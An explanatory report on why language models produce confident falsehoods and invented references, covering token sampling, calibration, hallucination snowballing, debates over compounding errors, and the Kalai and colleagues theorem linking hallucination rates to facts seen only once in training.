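# Why language models state falsehoods with confidence, and why they invent references

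## What is a confident error, and how does a language model write?

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models. Much of what they write is true, but their false statements tend to read just like the true ones, with the same fluency and equally specific names and dates. Researchers call these plausible falsehoods hallucinations. The best-known example is a reference to a paper or court case that does not exist.

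*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of this pattern. On 9 May 2025, three chatbots were asked for the title of the doctoral dissertation of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author. None of them searched the web. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", completed at Carnegie Mellon University in 2002. DeepSeek's R1 answered "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning", Harvard, 2005. Meta's Llama 4 Scout answered "Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Playing Games", MIT, 2007. The correct answer is *Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning*, Carnegie Mellon, 2001.

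GPT-4o named the right university and missed the year by one. All three titles are plausible for a computer scientist who works on learning theory, and none of the answers, as Kalai and colleagues print them, is hedged. Knowing how a language model writes helps explain how its answers can be so plausible and still be wrong.

### One token at a time

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In English, most common words are single tokens, but the string DEEPSEEK breaks into D, EEP, SEE and K. Given some text, the model estimates the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next.

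The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) works through an example with a vocabulary cut down to four tokens. Given the input "So long and thanks for", the network produces a score for each token: 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". A formula called softmax turns these scores into probabilities. It raises the number e to the power of each score, which gives about 3.32, 2.46, 1.11 and 0.61, and divides each result by their sum, 7.49. The resulting probabilities are 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the", 0.15 for "your" and 0.08 for "that".

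The program then has to pick one token. It could always take the most probable one, a method called greedy decoding, but Jurafsky and Martin note that this produces generic and repetitive text. The usual method is sampling, which picks a token at random, with each token's chance equal to its probability. For example, the program can draw a random number between 0 and 1. It picks "all" if the number is below 0.44, "the" if it is between 0.44 and 0.77, "your" if it is between 0.77 and 0.92, and "that" if it is higher. If the number is 0.61, the program picks "the".

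The program then adds the chosen token to the input and runs the network again on the longer text. If the program drew "all", the input would now be "So long and thanks for all". In the textbook's example, the next distribution gives "the" 0.77, "your" 0.17, "our" 0.04 and "of" 0.02. The probability of a longer string is the product of the probabilities at each step, so the model assigns "all the" a probability of 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. The program repeats this process until it draws a special token that marks the end of the text.

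Developers can adjust the draw with a setting called temperature. The program divides every score by the temperature τ before it applies softmax:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{u_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{u_j/\tau}}$$

Here $u_i$ is the score of token $i$ and $p_i$ its probability. A low temperature widens the gaps between the scores and pushes the draw towards the top candidate; a high one flattens the distribution. For the four tokens above, Jurafsky and Martin give these values:

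| Token | τ = 0.1 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 1 | τ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| the | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| your | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| that | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.23 |

Lowering the temperature makes a model's answers more consistent, but doesn't necessarily make them more accurate. Suppose, as an invented example, that the input is "Adam Kalai completed his dissertation in" and the four candidates are years with the same four scores. The year 2002 has the highest score, followed by the true year, 2001, then 2005 and 2007. At a temperature of 1, the model writes the true year about one time in three. At 0.1, it does so only about one time in twenty, because it almost always writes 2002. The lower temperature would have helped if the true year had the highest score, but temperature doesn't affect which year does.

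The same loop answers questions. If the input contains the question of who wrote *The Origin of Species*, followed by a cue for an answer, "Charles" is a very probable next token, and once "Charles" is in the input, so is "Darwin". The training text contains a great deal about Darwin and presumably much less about Adam Kalai, but the procedure is the same for both. The network computes a distribution, the program draws from it, and no step checks the result against the facts. Kalai and colleagues also asked another DeepSeek model, V3, three times for Kalai's birthday, with the instruction to respond only if it knew. It answered 3 July, then 15 June, then 1 January. His birthday is in autumn, so all three were wrong. This variation is roughly what one would expect from repeated draws from a distribution spread over many dates.

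### Where the probabilities come from

The scores depend on the network's parameters, the numbers inside it that training adjusts. One of Meta's older models, Llama 3.1 405B, has 405 billion of them. The first and largest stage of training is pretraining, in which the network processes an enormous body of text, in Llama's case more than 15 trillion tokens, and at each position assigns probabilities to the next token. The text itself supplies the correction. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the token that really came next: if "all" comes next in the example above, the penalty is 0.82, and if "that" does, it is 2.53. Training nudges the parameters so as to lower the average penalty. A network can pick up many facts this way, because knowing that Virginia Woolf wrote *A Room of One's Own* makes it easier to predict sentences about the book. But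 as OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary of the paper for general readers, points out, the statements in the training text carry no labels that mark them true or false. (Kalai and colleagues go further and argue that even flawless text would leave a model with errors.)

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues documents. If the input is a question, the model may well continue with an answer, since answers often follow questions in its training text, but it may also continue with more questions, as in an exam paper. Its probabilities approximate the patterns of that text, and it has not yet been trained to be useful.

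Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Jurafsky and Martin divide it into three stages. In instruction tuning, the model trains on instructions and questions paired with suitable responses. In preference alignment, it trains on pairs of responses, one chosen and one rejected by people or another model, and becomes more likely to produce the chosen kind. Reinforcement learning then rewards the model for reaching correct results on problems with a checkable answer, such as mathematics or logic puzzles. These stages change the probabilities, sometimes drastically, but the assistant still draws one token at a time, even when it apologises, reasons or cites a source.

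### Two meanings of "confident"

People may call a model's error confident because the model assigned a high probability to its answer, or because the wording sounds assured. The wording can sound assured because it has no hedge or because the model says it is 95% sure. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) calls the measurable versions of these token confidence, which researchers read from the probabilities, and verbalized confidence, which they get by having the model state its confidence in words or numbers.

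A user normally sees only the wording. The draw discards the probabilities, so "completed in 2002" looks the same on the screen whether 2002 had a probability of 0.95 or 0.44. The three false dissertation titles are worded confidently, but a reader can't tell from the wording whether the models had assigned them high probabilities.

To judge whether either sort of confidence deserves trust, researchers check whether it is calibrated. In the standard example, a weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which she announces a 70% chance of rain, on about 20% of the days for which she announces 20%, and so on for every figure she uses. Kalai and colleagues trace this definition to a 1982 paper by Dawid. For a language model, it means that about 70% of the claims held at 70% confidence are true. A forecaster can be calibrated without knowing which days are more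 likely to be rainy. In a town where it rains three days in ten, she would be perfectly calibrated if she announced 30% every morning.

Base models do rather well by this standard. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) tested models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on question-answering sets, grouping answers that had the same meaning. Nearly all the base models, even the small ones, were well calibrated when they had to answer directly. Post-training could break this, and so could letting the model reason step by step before it answered. Charts of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which OpenAI published in 2023 and Kalai and colleagues reprint, also show good calibration after pretraining and visibly worse calibration after reinforcement learning.

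A model's probabilities can be informative, at least before post-training, but the confidence it states can be far too high. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, tested five small, open, post-trained models on MMLU-Pro, a hard test with ten options per question. For each question, they measured the model's confidence from the probabilities of the answer letters, then asked it to state its confidence as a number between 0 and 1. The models answered between 16% and 29% of the questions correctly. Their stated confidence was on average 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy, and 25 to 60 points above the confidence measured from their probabilities. A model could therefore spread its probability over several options and then report near-certainty about the one it had picked.

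This is good evidence that the two measures can differ, but weaker evidence about how much they differ in general. On four easier tests, Karmakar and Chatterjee found little difference in calibration between them, or a difference whose direction varied, and their largest model had under 8 billion parameters. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes a similar pattern in small post-trained models, which report near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time whether they are right or wrong. It also cites work that found the confidence reports of seven frontier models uninformative. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* cites one comparison with the opposite result, in which stated confidence was better calibrated than the probabilities, and another in which it was worse for less common questions. It argues that the method of measurement can decide which looks better.

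*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) compared how models and people use words for probability. It found that models rank the words in much the same order as people do, but attach poorly calibrated values to them. A chatbot's "probably" is therefore some evidence of doubt, but not a measured probability.

### What counts as a hallucination

This report follows OpenAI in defining hallucinations as "plausible but false statements generated by language models". The definition requires plausibility because gibberish would mislead nobody. Some researchers instead use the word for any output that lacks support in the training data or in the user's input, which would include a guess that happens to be correct. Many also separate errors that conflict with the input, such as a wrong count of the letter D in DEEPSEEK, from errors about the outside world, such as the dissertation titles.

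"Hallucination" remains the common term, but some authors object to it. A person who hallucinates perceives something that is not there, and Kalai and colleagues concede that a language model's error is fundamentally different. Some authors prefer "confabulation", a clinical term for filling a gap in memory with invented detail, without intending to deceive. It fits the dissertation case better, because the error there was closer to a failure of recall than of perception, but it still describes the model in terms of the human mind. Some philosophers argue for "bullshit", in the technical sense of speech without regard for truth.

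### Faulty references

Reference errors differ in ways that matter for counting or catching them. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) separates references to papers that do not exist from references that give wrong details for real papers.

A fabricated reference cites a work that does not exist. An example invented for this report is T. Okonjo-Reyes and M. Lindqvist, "Tidal Error in Small Harbours", *Journal of Coastal Instruments* 14 (2011), pages 201–219. The authors, article and journal do not exist. Searching a library catalogue will usually show that something is wrong with such a reference.

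A corrupted reference points to a real work but gets one or more details wrong. Another invented example is Adam Kalai, *Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning*, doctoral dissertation, Carnegie Mellon University, 2004. The dissertation exists, but the year should be 2001. *CiteAudit* (2026), a test set for programs that check references, lists errors of this kind, including the wrong journal or conference, the wrong year, and an identifier that is invalid or belongs to a different work. These errors are hard to catch by comparing text because the reference looks complete and most of it matches the real one.

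An unsupported citation gives the details of a real work correctly, but the work does not say what the writer cites it for. Suppose an essay cites *Why Language Models Hallucinate* for the claim that no language model can ever avoid hallucinating. The paper is real and the title is right, but Kalai and colleagues argue that a model could avoid these errors by declining to answer when it is unsure. A reader would have to open the paper to discover the mistake.

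Fabricated and corrupted references are harder to tell apart than the invented examples suggest. GPT-4o's answer about the dissertation named a real author, the right university and the right kind of document, but gave a false title and year. One checker might call that a badly corrupted reference to the real dissertation, and another might call it a fabricated reference to a dissertation nobody wrote. Counts of bad references depend on such choices. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of citations in research on computing education, counts a reference as hallucinated only if it contains details that are verifiably made up. It excludes entries that only leave out an author or a venue, because people were writing careless references long before language models existed.

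## How does writing token by token turn a guess into a detailed falsehood?

A language model can't take back a token it has written, so an early token that commits it to a wrong answer affects everything it writes afterward. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 whether 9791 is prime (divisible by no whole number except 1 and itself). It is, but GPT-4 replied that it isn't and that it factors into 13 × 751, which is actually 9763.

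The reply began with "No". To get this first token right, the network would have had to rule out a long series of possible divisors in a single pass. Suppose, with invented figures, that it gave "No" a probability of 0.55 and "Yes" 0.45. Once the program has picked "No", it runs the network on an input that includes this false answer. People who write that a number isn't prime often go on to give its factors, so "It can be factored into" becomes a likely continuation, and after those words only a number will fit. No number would be correct, but the network still has to spread its probability over the vocabulary, and 13 looks like a reasonable factor. After "13 ×", a plausible second number has to be about the right size, and 751 is.

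The finished reply doesn't show that its start was nearly a toss-up. Each later token may have had a high probability, because it fitted the tokens before it.

A wrong answer can include true details. Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether New Hampshire had ever had a US senator who studied at the University of Pennsylvania. GPT-4 said yes and named John P. Hale. It correctly gave the dates of his two periods in the Senate and his 1827 degree from Bowdoin College, then falsely added that he had later attended law school at Pennsylvania. GPT-4 had already answered yes, and the false claim provided the link to Pennsylvania that would make that answer correct. A reader who checked the dates would find them right and might trust the rest.

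### The snowballing experiments

Zhang and colleagues called this pattern hallucination snowballing. To measure it, they wrote 500 yes/no questions of each of three types and put them to GPT-4 and to ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. When a model answered wrongly, they took the false claim from its explanation and asked the same model about it in a new session. For the example above, they asked whether 9791 is divisible by 13 and whether it is divisible by 751. GPT-4 answered "No" both times. Its results were as follows:

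| Question | Right answer | Wrong answers | False claims rejected in a new session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this number, a prime between 1,000 and 20,000, prime? | Yes | 374 of 500 (75%) | 346 of 374 (93%) |
| Did a senator from this state attend this college? | No | 435 of 500 (87%) | 323 of 435 (74%) |
| Given 12 one-way flights, can one get from this city to that one? | No | 442 of 500 (88%) | 417 of 442 (94%) |

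On average, GPT-4 rejected 87% of its own false claims, and ChatGPT rejected about two thirds. ChatGPT rejected only 37% of its false factorisations, so in most of those cases it may have been unable to do the arithmetic.

The error rates are a poor guide to how accurate these models were in general, because Zhang and colleagues chose questions that they expected no network of this kind to answer reliably in a single pass. All the questions of one type also had the same right answer, so a model that tended to answer "No" to questions about primes would have failed nearly all of them. The rejection rates are more informative, since they suggest that GPT-4 could often have avoided the supporting claim even after getting the main question wrong. But the right reply to a question about a false factor is always "No", so any tendency to answer "No" would have made the rejection rates overstate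 what a model knew.

### Why the likeliest token is no cure

Random sampling did not cause these errors, because the results above come from greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token. Error rates also hardly changed when Zhang and colleagues raised the temperature to 0.6 and then 0.9. GPT-4's stayed at 83% and then fell to 82%, and ChatGPT's went from 60% to 59%.

The most likely next token doesn't always begin the most likely answer. In the invented figures used earlier, "No" has a probability of 0.55 and "Yes" has 0.45. After "Yes", the model has little to add except that the number is prime. If that continuation has a probability of 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of 0.45 × 0.9, or about 0.41. After "No", the probability is spread over many possible factorisations. If the most likely of them has a probability of 0.1, that complete answer has a probability of only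 0.055. Greedy decoding still picks "No" because it compares only the first tokens.

A method called beam search keeps several partial texts going and compares their total probabilities, so it might recover the "Yes" answer here. Zhang and colleagues suggested using it but couldn't test it, because OpenAI's interface didn't offer it. It also wouldn't help when the most likely complete answer is false, as it may have been for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation.

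### Reasoning before the answer

Delaying the answer did help. GPT-4 had opened with "Yes" or "No" in 96% of cases, and ChatGPT in 98%. When Zhang and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" to each question, GPT-4's average error rate fell from 83% to 4% and ChatGPT's from 60% to 9%. Neither model got any of the senator questions wrong. The network now had many passes before it answered, and each intermediate result became input for the next step.

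But the model can also commit to an error while writing out its working. In one flight problem, ChatGPT listed three onward flights from a city that had two, then chose the one that didn't exist. GPT-4 made only 58 errors with the new prompt, and in 55 of them it could still reject its own false claim when asked about it separately.

Reasoning models are trained to write out long working before they answer, even without this prompt. The clearest evidence that this reduces snowballing comes from *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), which studied how models carry out long series of easy steps. It found that past errors in the input made new errors more likely, an effect it calls self-conditioning. Hiding older turns from the model helped, while prompting it to check its own work didn't fully remove the effect. In the main experiment, as summarised in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon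 Reliability* (2026), models with 4 to 32 billion parameters looked up numbers in a dictionary and kept a running sum. Larger models still showed self-conditioning, but switching on thinking mode, which makes models reason before answering, removed it. The effect of model size is unsettled, since *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) reports that hallucinations snowball faster in bigger models.

The result may not carry over to factual questions, because a model can recompute a running sum but not a forgotten fact. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that reasoning models hallucinated more than other models on several fact-seeking tests. The studies it covers predate the strongest current models, so they are better evidence that reasoning doesn't guarantee accuracy than of how often today's models fail. *Reasoning Error from Known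 Fact* (2026) describes a more specific failure, in which a reasoning model has the relevant knowledge but states something false in its working because the preceding text misled it. The paper describes this as very common among the hallucinations of reasoning models.

Wrong answers already in the input strongly influence a model even when it didn't choose them. *Pigeonholing* (2026) placed wrong answers to difficult multiple-choice science questions in the context of seven open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download). These answers were picked at random from the available options. When the models then answered wrongly, they repeated a planted answer more than 75% of the time. Having an answer in the context also raised the models' confidence, as measured from their probabilities, even when that answer was wrong.

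*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models often left an error standing in their own output but corrected the identical error when it was presented as a user's. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) puts the average rate of this blind spot at 64.5% across 14 open models, and reports that adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the rate by 89.3%. "Wait" seems to reverse the effect of commitment, because the likely continuation is then a correction rather than the justification that would tend to follow "No".

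### Do errors compound?

Yann LeCun, a computer scientist who was then at Meta and New York University, has argued that the problem is much more general. In his lecture slides, LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, starts from a probability e that any given token takes the text outside the set of correct answers. The token then has a probability of 1 − e of staying inside, and if the errors are independent, the chance that all n tokens of an answer stay inside is

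$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n$$

With e = 0.001 and n = 1,000 (roughly 750 words of English), the formula gives 0.999^1,000, or about 37%. At 5,000 tokens, it gives less than 1%. LeCun concludes that the fault is "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

The algebra is sound, so the dispute is about the assumptions. Miranda (2026) lists three in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*: the error rate is the same at every position, errors are independent, and the model never recovers from an error. LeCun himself calls independence "a very strong assumption" in a Lex Fridman Podcast interview (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*).

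Snowballing is evidence that token errors are not independent of one another. If 1,000-token answers contain an average of one wrong token each, and the errors are independent, about 37% of the answers contain none. If each initial error instead leads to four more, the errors come in clumps of five. There is then an average of one clump for every five answers, and about 82% of the answers contain no errors. For the same total number of errors, clumping leaves more answers without errors but makes the bad answers worse.

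Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, also reject the idea that every token carries the same risk. They separate a small number k of key tokens, such as those that state a fact or a logical relation, from the rest, which the surrounding text largely determines:

$$P(\text{correct}) \approx (1-e_{\text{key}})^k \,(1-e_{\text{non}})^{n-k}$$

Here $e_{\text{key}}$ is the error rate for key tokens and $e_{\text{non}}$ is the rate for all other tokens. The researchers expect $e_{\text{non}}$ to approach zero as the context grows, and they cite a measurement that about 9% of tokens in natural text depend on distant context.

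This split doesn't by itself make long texts more likely to be free of errors. If 9% of tokens are key tokens, a 1,000-token text has 90 of them. With an error rate of 1.1% for each and none for the others, the chance of an error-free text is again about 37%, and it keeps falling as the text gets longer. The decay slows only if the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the text. If that number stopped at 20, for example, the chance would settle at about 80% however long the text became. Arbuzov and colleagues hypothesise such slow growth, but they acknowledge that nobody has yet measured the number of key tokens and the two error rates together on one benchmark.

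The assumption that models can't recover from an error is weaker still. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) says that a model can't roll back an early error. The wrong token does stay in the input, but the model can go on to write that its first answer was mistaken and that 13 × 751 is 9,763. In the online debate *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"*, one commenter replies to LeCun that a model reasoning in writing can reach a wrong answer and then revise it, so the probability of error can fall as well as rise.

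Miranda suggests a model with two states, on track and off track, and some chance of moving back. Suppose a text goes off track with a probability of 0.001 at each token and returns with a probability of 0.01. As the text grew, its chance of being on track would level off at about 91%. Miranda offers this kind of model as a hypothesis to test, particularly for systems in which a program checks each step. LeCun's formula could still describe how often a long text contains no errors, but an error that the model has caught along the way matters much less to someone who needs a correct final answer.

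LeCun's defenders have a version of the argument that doesn't assume errors are independent. During pretraining, the model always predicts the next token of text somebody else wrote. When it generates, it has to continue its own text, including its mistakes. This mismatch is called exposure bias. One participant in the debate gives the example of a model that wrongly writes, in a chess commentary, that the queen has been captured. Chess books rarely contain that mistake, so the model is now continuing text unlike its training data, and its next moves get worse. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) found that errors in generated text accumulated more than the error rate at each step would produce.

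The same participant thought that fixing the problem would require a collection of model mistakes and corrections many times larger than the internet. That now looks too pessimistic, given how much a single "Wait" can help a model correct itself and how far a thinking mode can suppress self-conditioning. The concern about unfamiliar text is still reasonable, but it doesn't imply that every long answer must fail.

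### One word at a time

Kalai and colleagues go further and deny that writing in sequence is the root cause of the falsehoods. In purely statistical terms, they argue, producing one word at a time matters no more for a model than for a human speaker. Any set of probabilities over complete texts can be rewritten as probabilities for each next word given the words before it. A model that had these exactly right, and whose training text was free of errors, would never write an opening that it couldn't finish correctly. It would write "Adam Kalai was born on" only if it could supply the right date.

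Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that this argument leaves out the computation needed to find the next word, and that a particular network design can add errors of its own. The question about 9791 is an example of the first limitation, because the right first token exists but the network can't reliably work it out in one pass.

Even if a perfect next-word predictor can exist, training won't necessarily produce one. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, demonstrated this with a simple puzzle. Several paths lead away from a central point, and the model has to write out the one that reaches a given goal. The only hard step is the first, choosing the path. In training, the model sees the correct earlier steps while it predicts each later one, so it can learn to follow whichever path it is on without learning how to choose. Networks of two different designs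 failed in this way. Their later steps could follow correctly from a wrong first step, much as a factorisation follows from "No". Checking and backtracking while writing can't fully repair this failure, because the network never learned to choose.

A model that writes one token at a time can still consider words that come later. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) examined how the company's small model Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a rhyming couplet. The first line ended in "grab it", and the model ended the second with "rabbit". At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, the researchers found features (patterns of activity that they could link to concepts) for both "rabbit" and "habit".

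They then changed this activity to test whether it affected what the model wrote. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a line leading to "habit" instead, with different words in the middle to fit. When they injected features for "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, the line ended with the injected word in 70% of cases. In the original couplet, such changes had an effect only when made at the line break.

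This is strong evidence of planning, but only in one model and one kind of task. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated, and their method gave satisfying explanations for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The evidence still counts against the blanket claim in LeCun's slides that such models can't plan their answers. But planning doesn't make an answer true, since a model could presumably plan a false ending just as smoothly.

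### Which errors come from this way of writing?

A model's false factors and non-existent flights are the best candidates for errors caused by writing token by token. GPT-4 could usually reject these claims when shown them separately, and most of the wrong answers disappeared when it worked through the problem first. It was able to do better, but it had committed to an answer before it could use that ability.

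Facts that a model doesn't know are different. *From Architecture to Output* (2026) tested three models, including a reasoning model, on facts they did not know. When the experimenters replaced the claim made early in an answer, the share of answers with a later error fell from 92.5% to 48.1%, and the average number of false claims fell from 1.70 to 0.75. So the early claim affects how many false claims follow. The replacement may have broken a chain of elaboration, or the new opening may have prompted fewer inventions; the experiment can't separate these explanations. But whether the replacement was true made no detectable difference. Only 1 of 111 errors passed a strict test for snowballing, which required that the replacement repaired the error and that the model gave the right fact when asked separately.

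The gap between that figure and GPT-4's 87% largely reflects the choice of questions. Zhang and colleagues looked for cases where an early commitment leads the model to state something it can recognise as false, while *From Architecture to Output* used questions on which the model had little knowledge. Neither study shows how common each kind of error is in everyday use. The wrong titles for Kalai's dissertation probably came from a lack of knowledge. Writing token by token added a university, a year and confident wording, but a model that lacks the title can't recover it by writing the answer in a different order.

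## Why does training on true text still produce false statements?

A model can produce false statements even if its training text contains none, because pretraining rewards it for matching the patterns of that text. Obituaries give dates of birth, so a model that imitates obituaries will give them too, even when it has not seen the right date. It could state that the date is unknown or write about something else, but its text would then match obituaries less closely. Kalai and colleagues turned this idea into a theorem about how often such a model must be wrong.

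The theorem can't cover every model, because some never make errors. A model that always answers "I don't know" never states falsehoods, nor does one that only reproduces documents from error-free training text. Both do badly at pretraining's task of matching the probabilities of the language the text came from. The perfect predictor described earlier would also make no errors, but would need an impractical amount of text. The theorem is informative about models that have learned from a limited sample and match the language's probabilities reasonably well.

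### From writing to judging

The proof compares writing valid responses with recognising them. It uses a test in which half the items are valid responses, drawn in proportion to how often they appear in the training text, and the other half are errors, each equally likely to be picked. A judge has to label each item valid or invalid. Kalai and colleagues call this the Is-It-Valid problem.

Any language model can serve as such a judge because it assigns a probability to every response. It accepts a response if the probability is above 1 divided by the number of possible errors, and rejects it otherwise. This check is only a step in the proof, and chatbots don't run it. The proof shows that a model's error rate as a writer is at least about twice its error rate as a judge.

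Suppose the training text never gives a certain person's birthday, and the model has to name one of 365 dates. With no evidence favoring any date, the model gives each a probability of 1/365. There are 364 possible errors, so the threshold is 1/364. Every date falls just below it, and the judge rejects them all. The judge's only mistake is rejecting the true date, but that date makes up half the test, so its error rate is 50%. When the model generates a date, it is wrong 364 times out of 365, or 99.7% of the time.

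For a model that responds to prompts, the general result is

$$\text{err} \ \ge\ 2\cdot \text{err}_{\text{iiv}} \;-\; \frac{\max_c |V_c|}{\min_c |E_c|} \;-\; \delta$$

Here err is the probability that the model responds with an error, and $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the judge's error rate. For a prompt $c$, $V_c$ is the set of valid responses and $E_c$ is the set of plausible errors. The fraction is the largest number of valid responses to any prompt divided by the smallest number of plausible errors for any prompt, and the judge's threshold is 1 divided by that smallest number. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between the share of the model's output that lies above the threshold and the share of the training text that does.

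The factor of 2 comes from the two ways in which the judge can be wrong. One is to accept an error. With a single prompt, each error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but if the judge accepts an error, the model writes it with a probability above 1/|E|, which is more than twice its share of the test.

The judge may also reject valid responses. Suppose the rejected ones make up 40% of the training text, and therefore 20% of the test. Responses below the threshold must then make up about 40% of the model's own output, give or take δ. Very little of that can be valid, because there are few valid responses below the threshold and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest must be errors, so the model's error rate is nearly 40%, about twice the judge's 20% error rate on the test.

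In the birthday example, no date is above the threshold, so δ is zero and the formula gives a minimum error rate of 1 − 1/364, which is almost exactly the true rate. But if the model put all its probability on 3 July and that date was wrong, δ would be 1 and the minimum would fall to zero, even though the model would always err. A large δ allows a model to avoid errors but doesn't ensure that it will.

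### Facts that no pattern predicts

A model can learn to recognise valid spelling because spelling follows patterns, and it can learn facts that its training text repeats. Language models rarely hallucinate about the capitals of countries, for example, which all appear many times (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the *Nature* version of their work). Birthdays follow no pattern, so knowing a million of them doesn't help a model predict another person's.

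Kalai and colleagues model such arbitrary facts by giving each question one correct answer, chosen at random and independently of every other answer. If the training text never answers a question, the correct answer can't have influenced the model, so it might as well have been drawn at random after training. No judge can recognise such an answer better than chance on average. A judge's error rate on these facts is therefore about one half, and the factor of 2 gives a writing error rate close to 100%.

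The model's overall error rate depends on how often it has to answer questions that its training text left unanswered. Nobody can count the missing facts directly, but a method that Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953 can estimate how often they will come up.

Suppose a naturalist catches 100 butterflies, and 20 of them are each the only one of their species in the catch. The method estimates a 20% chance that the next butterfly will belong to a new species. If the 100 butterflies are put in random order, the last one belongs to a new species only if none of the other 99 share its species. That is true of 20 of the 100, so the last butterfly has a 20% chance of being new, and the next one caught should have roughly the same chance.

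A singleton is a fact that appears exactly once in the training text. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of singletons divided by the number of training examples, N. If 1,000 statements about birthdays include 800 about Einstein and one about each of 200 obscure people, the singleton rate is 20%, although 200 of the 201 people appear only once.

These 200 birthdays suggest that about 20% of further birthday statements would concern people who don't appear in the training text. A model that imitates the text will sometimes write about such people, and it will have to guess their birthdays. The theorem doesn't imply that the model will get the 200 birthdays themselves wrong, since it could memorise them all.

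### How many birthdays must a model get wrong?

For arbitrary facts, the theorem guarantees with at least 99% probability that

$$\text{err} \ \ge\ \text{sr} \;-\; \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} \;-\; \frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt N} \;-\; \delta$$

The 2 is there because each question has two valid responses, the true date and "I don't know". With a singleton rate of 20% and 364 wrong dates per person, the terms are:

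| Term | N = 1,000,000 | N = 1,000,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Singleton rate | 20% | 20% |
| 2/364 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| (35 + 6 ln N)/√N | 11.8% | 0.5% |
| Minimum error rate | about 8% − δ | about 19% − δ |

With a billion training examples, a perfectly calibrated model must therefore get at least about 19% of its responses wrong. The minimum is lower for a million examples because the third term, which allows for an unlucky sample, is larger when the sample is smaller. The lower minimum doesn't mean that a model trained on less data is more accurate. At 100,000 examples, the allowance is about 33%, and the theorem no longer guarantees any errors.

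Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model needn't do much worse than this minimum. Their example is a model that memorises every answer in its training text. Given a new question, it outputs "I don't know" at the same rate as the text and otherwise picks an answer at random. For a billion examples, its error rate is at most about 20.0%, so the theorem's minimum is nearly as high as it could be. For a million, its error rate is at most about 21%, well above the minimum of 8%.

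Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, had already proved a similar bound for text written without a prompt. They used the example of posts about who ate what for lunch, where and when. If half of these posts appear only once in the training data, a calibrated model should invent about half of the lunches it describes.

### Why pretraining favours calibration

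These minimums mean little if δ is large, so the argument also needs a reason to expect that pretraining will make it small. Suppose a model puts 80% of its probability on responses above the threshold, while only 60% of the training text lies there. δ is then 0.2. Now multiply the probability of every response above the threshold by a number s, and rescale everything so that the probabilities again add up to 1. The average training penalty changes by

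$$\ln\bigl(1+0.8\,(s-1)\bigr) - 0.6\ln s$$

With s = 0.9, the penalty falls by about 0.02, so the model can improve its score by slightly lowering the probabilities of its most likely responses. In general, the slope of the penalty at s = 1 has magnitude δ, so some small adjustment like this would help whenever δ isn't zero. If a model can make such adjustments and its training has reached a point where small changes no longer help, its δ should be near zero.

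A model that gives every possible response the same probability has a δ of zero, so it is calibrated even though it has learned nothing, like the forecaster who announces 30% every morning. A model does learn a great deal in pretraining, but where the text contains no pattern to learn, a calibrated model still spreads probability over many answers. Sampling from that distribution would produce answers like the three wrong birthdays DeepSeek-V3 gave for Adam Kalai.

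The tests described earlier, in which base models were well calibrated on questions, support this account. But Kalai and Vempala point out that the GPT-4 charts show calibration on a multiple-choice test, while their theorem concerns freely generated text. Calibration is much harder to measure in free text because one fact can be worded in countless ways. The 2025 theorem needs only a weaker property, since δ compares the two shares at a single threshold. An auditor could estimate δ by comparing a sample of training text with a sample of the model's output.

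### Is hallucination inevitable?

Illinois Tech's library guide *Hallucinations are inherent to AI* states that hallucinations are now known to be inevitable. Its notes list the paper by Kalai and colleagues, but they reject that claim outright in their summary for general readers. The title of the earlier paper by Kalai and Vempala also suggests the claim, but they warn against this reading in their introduction.

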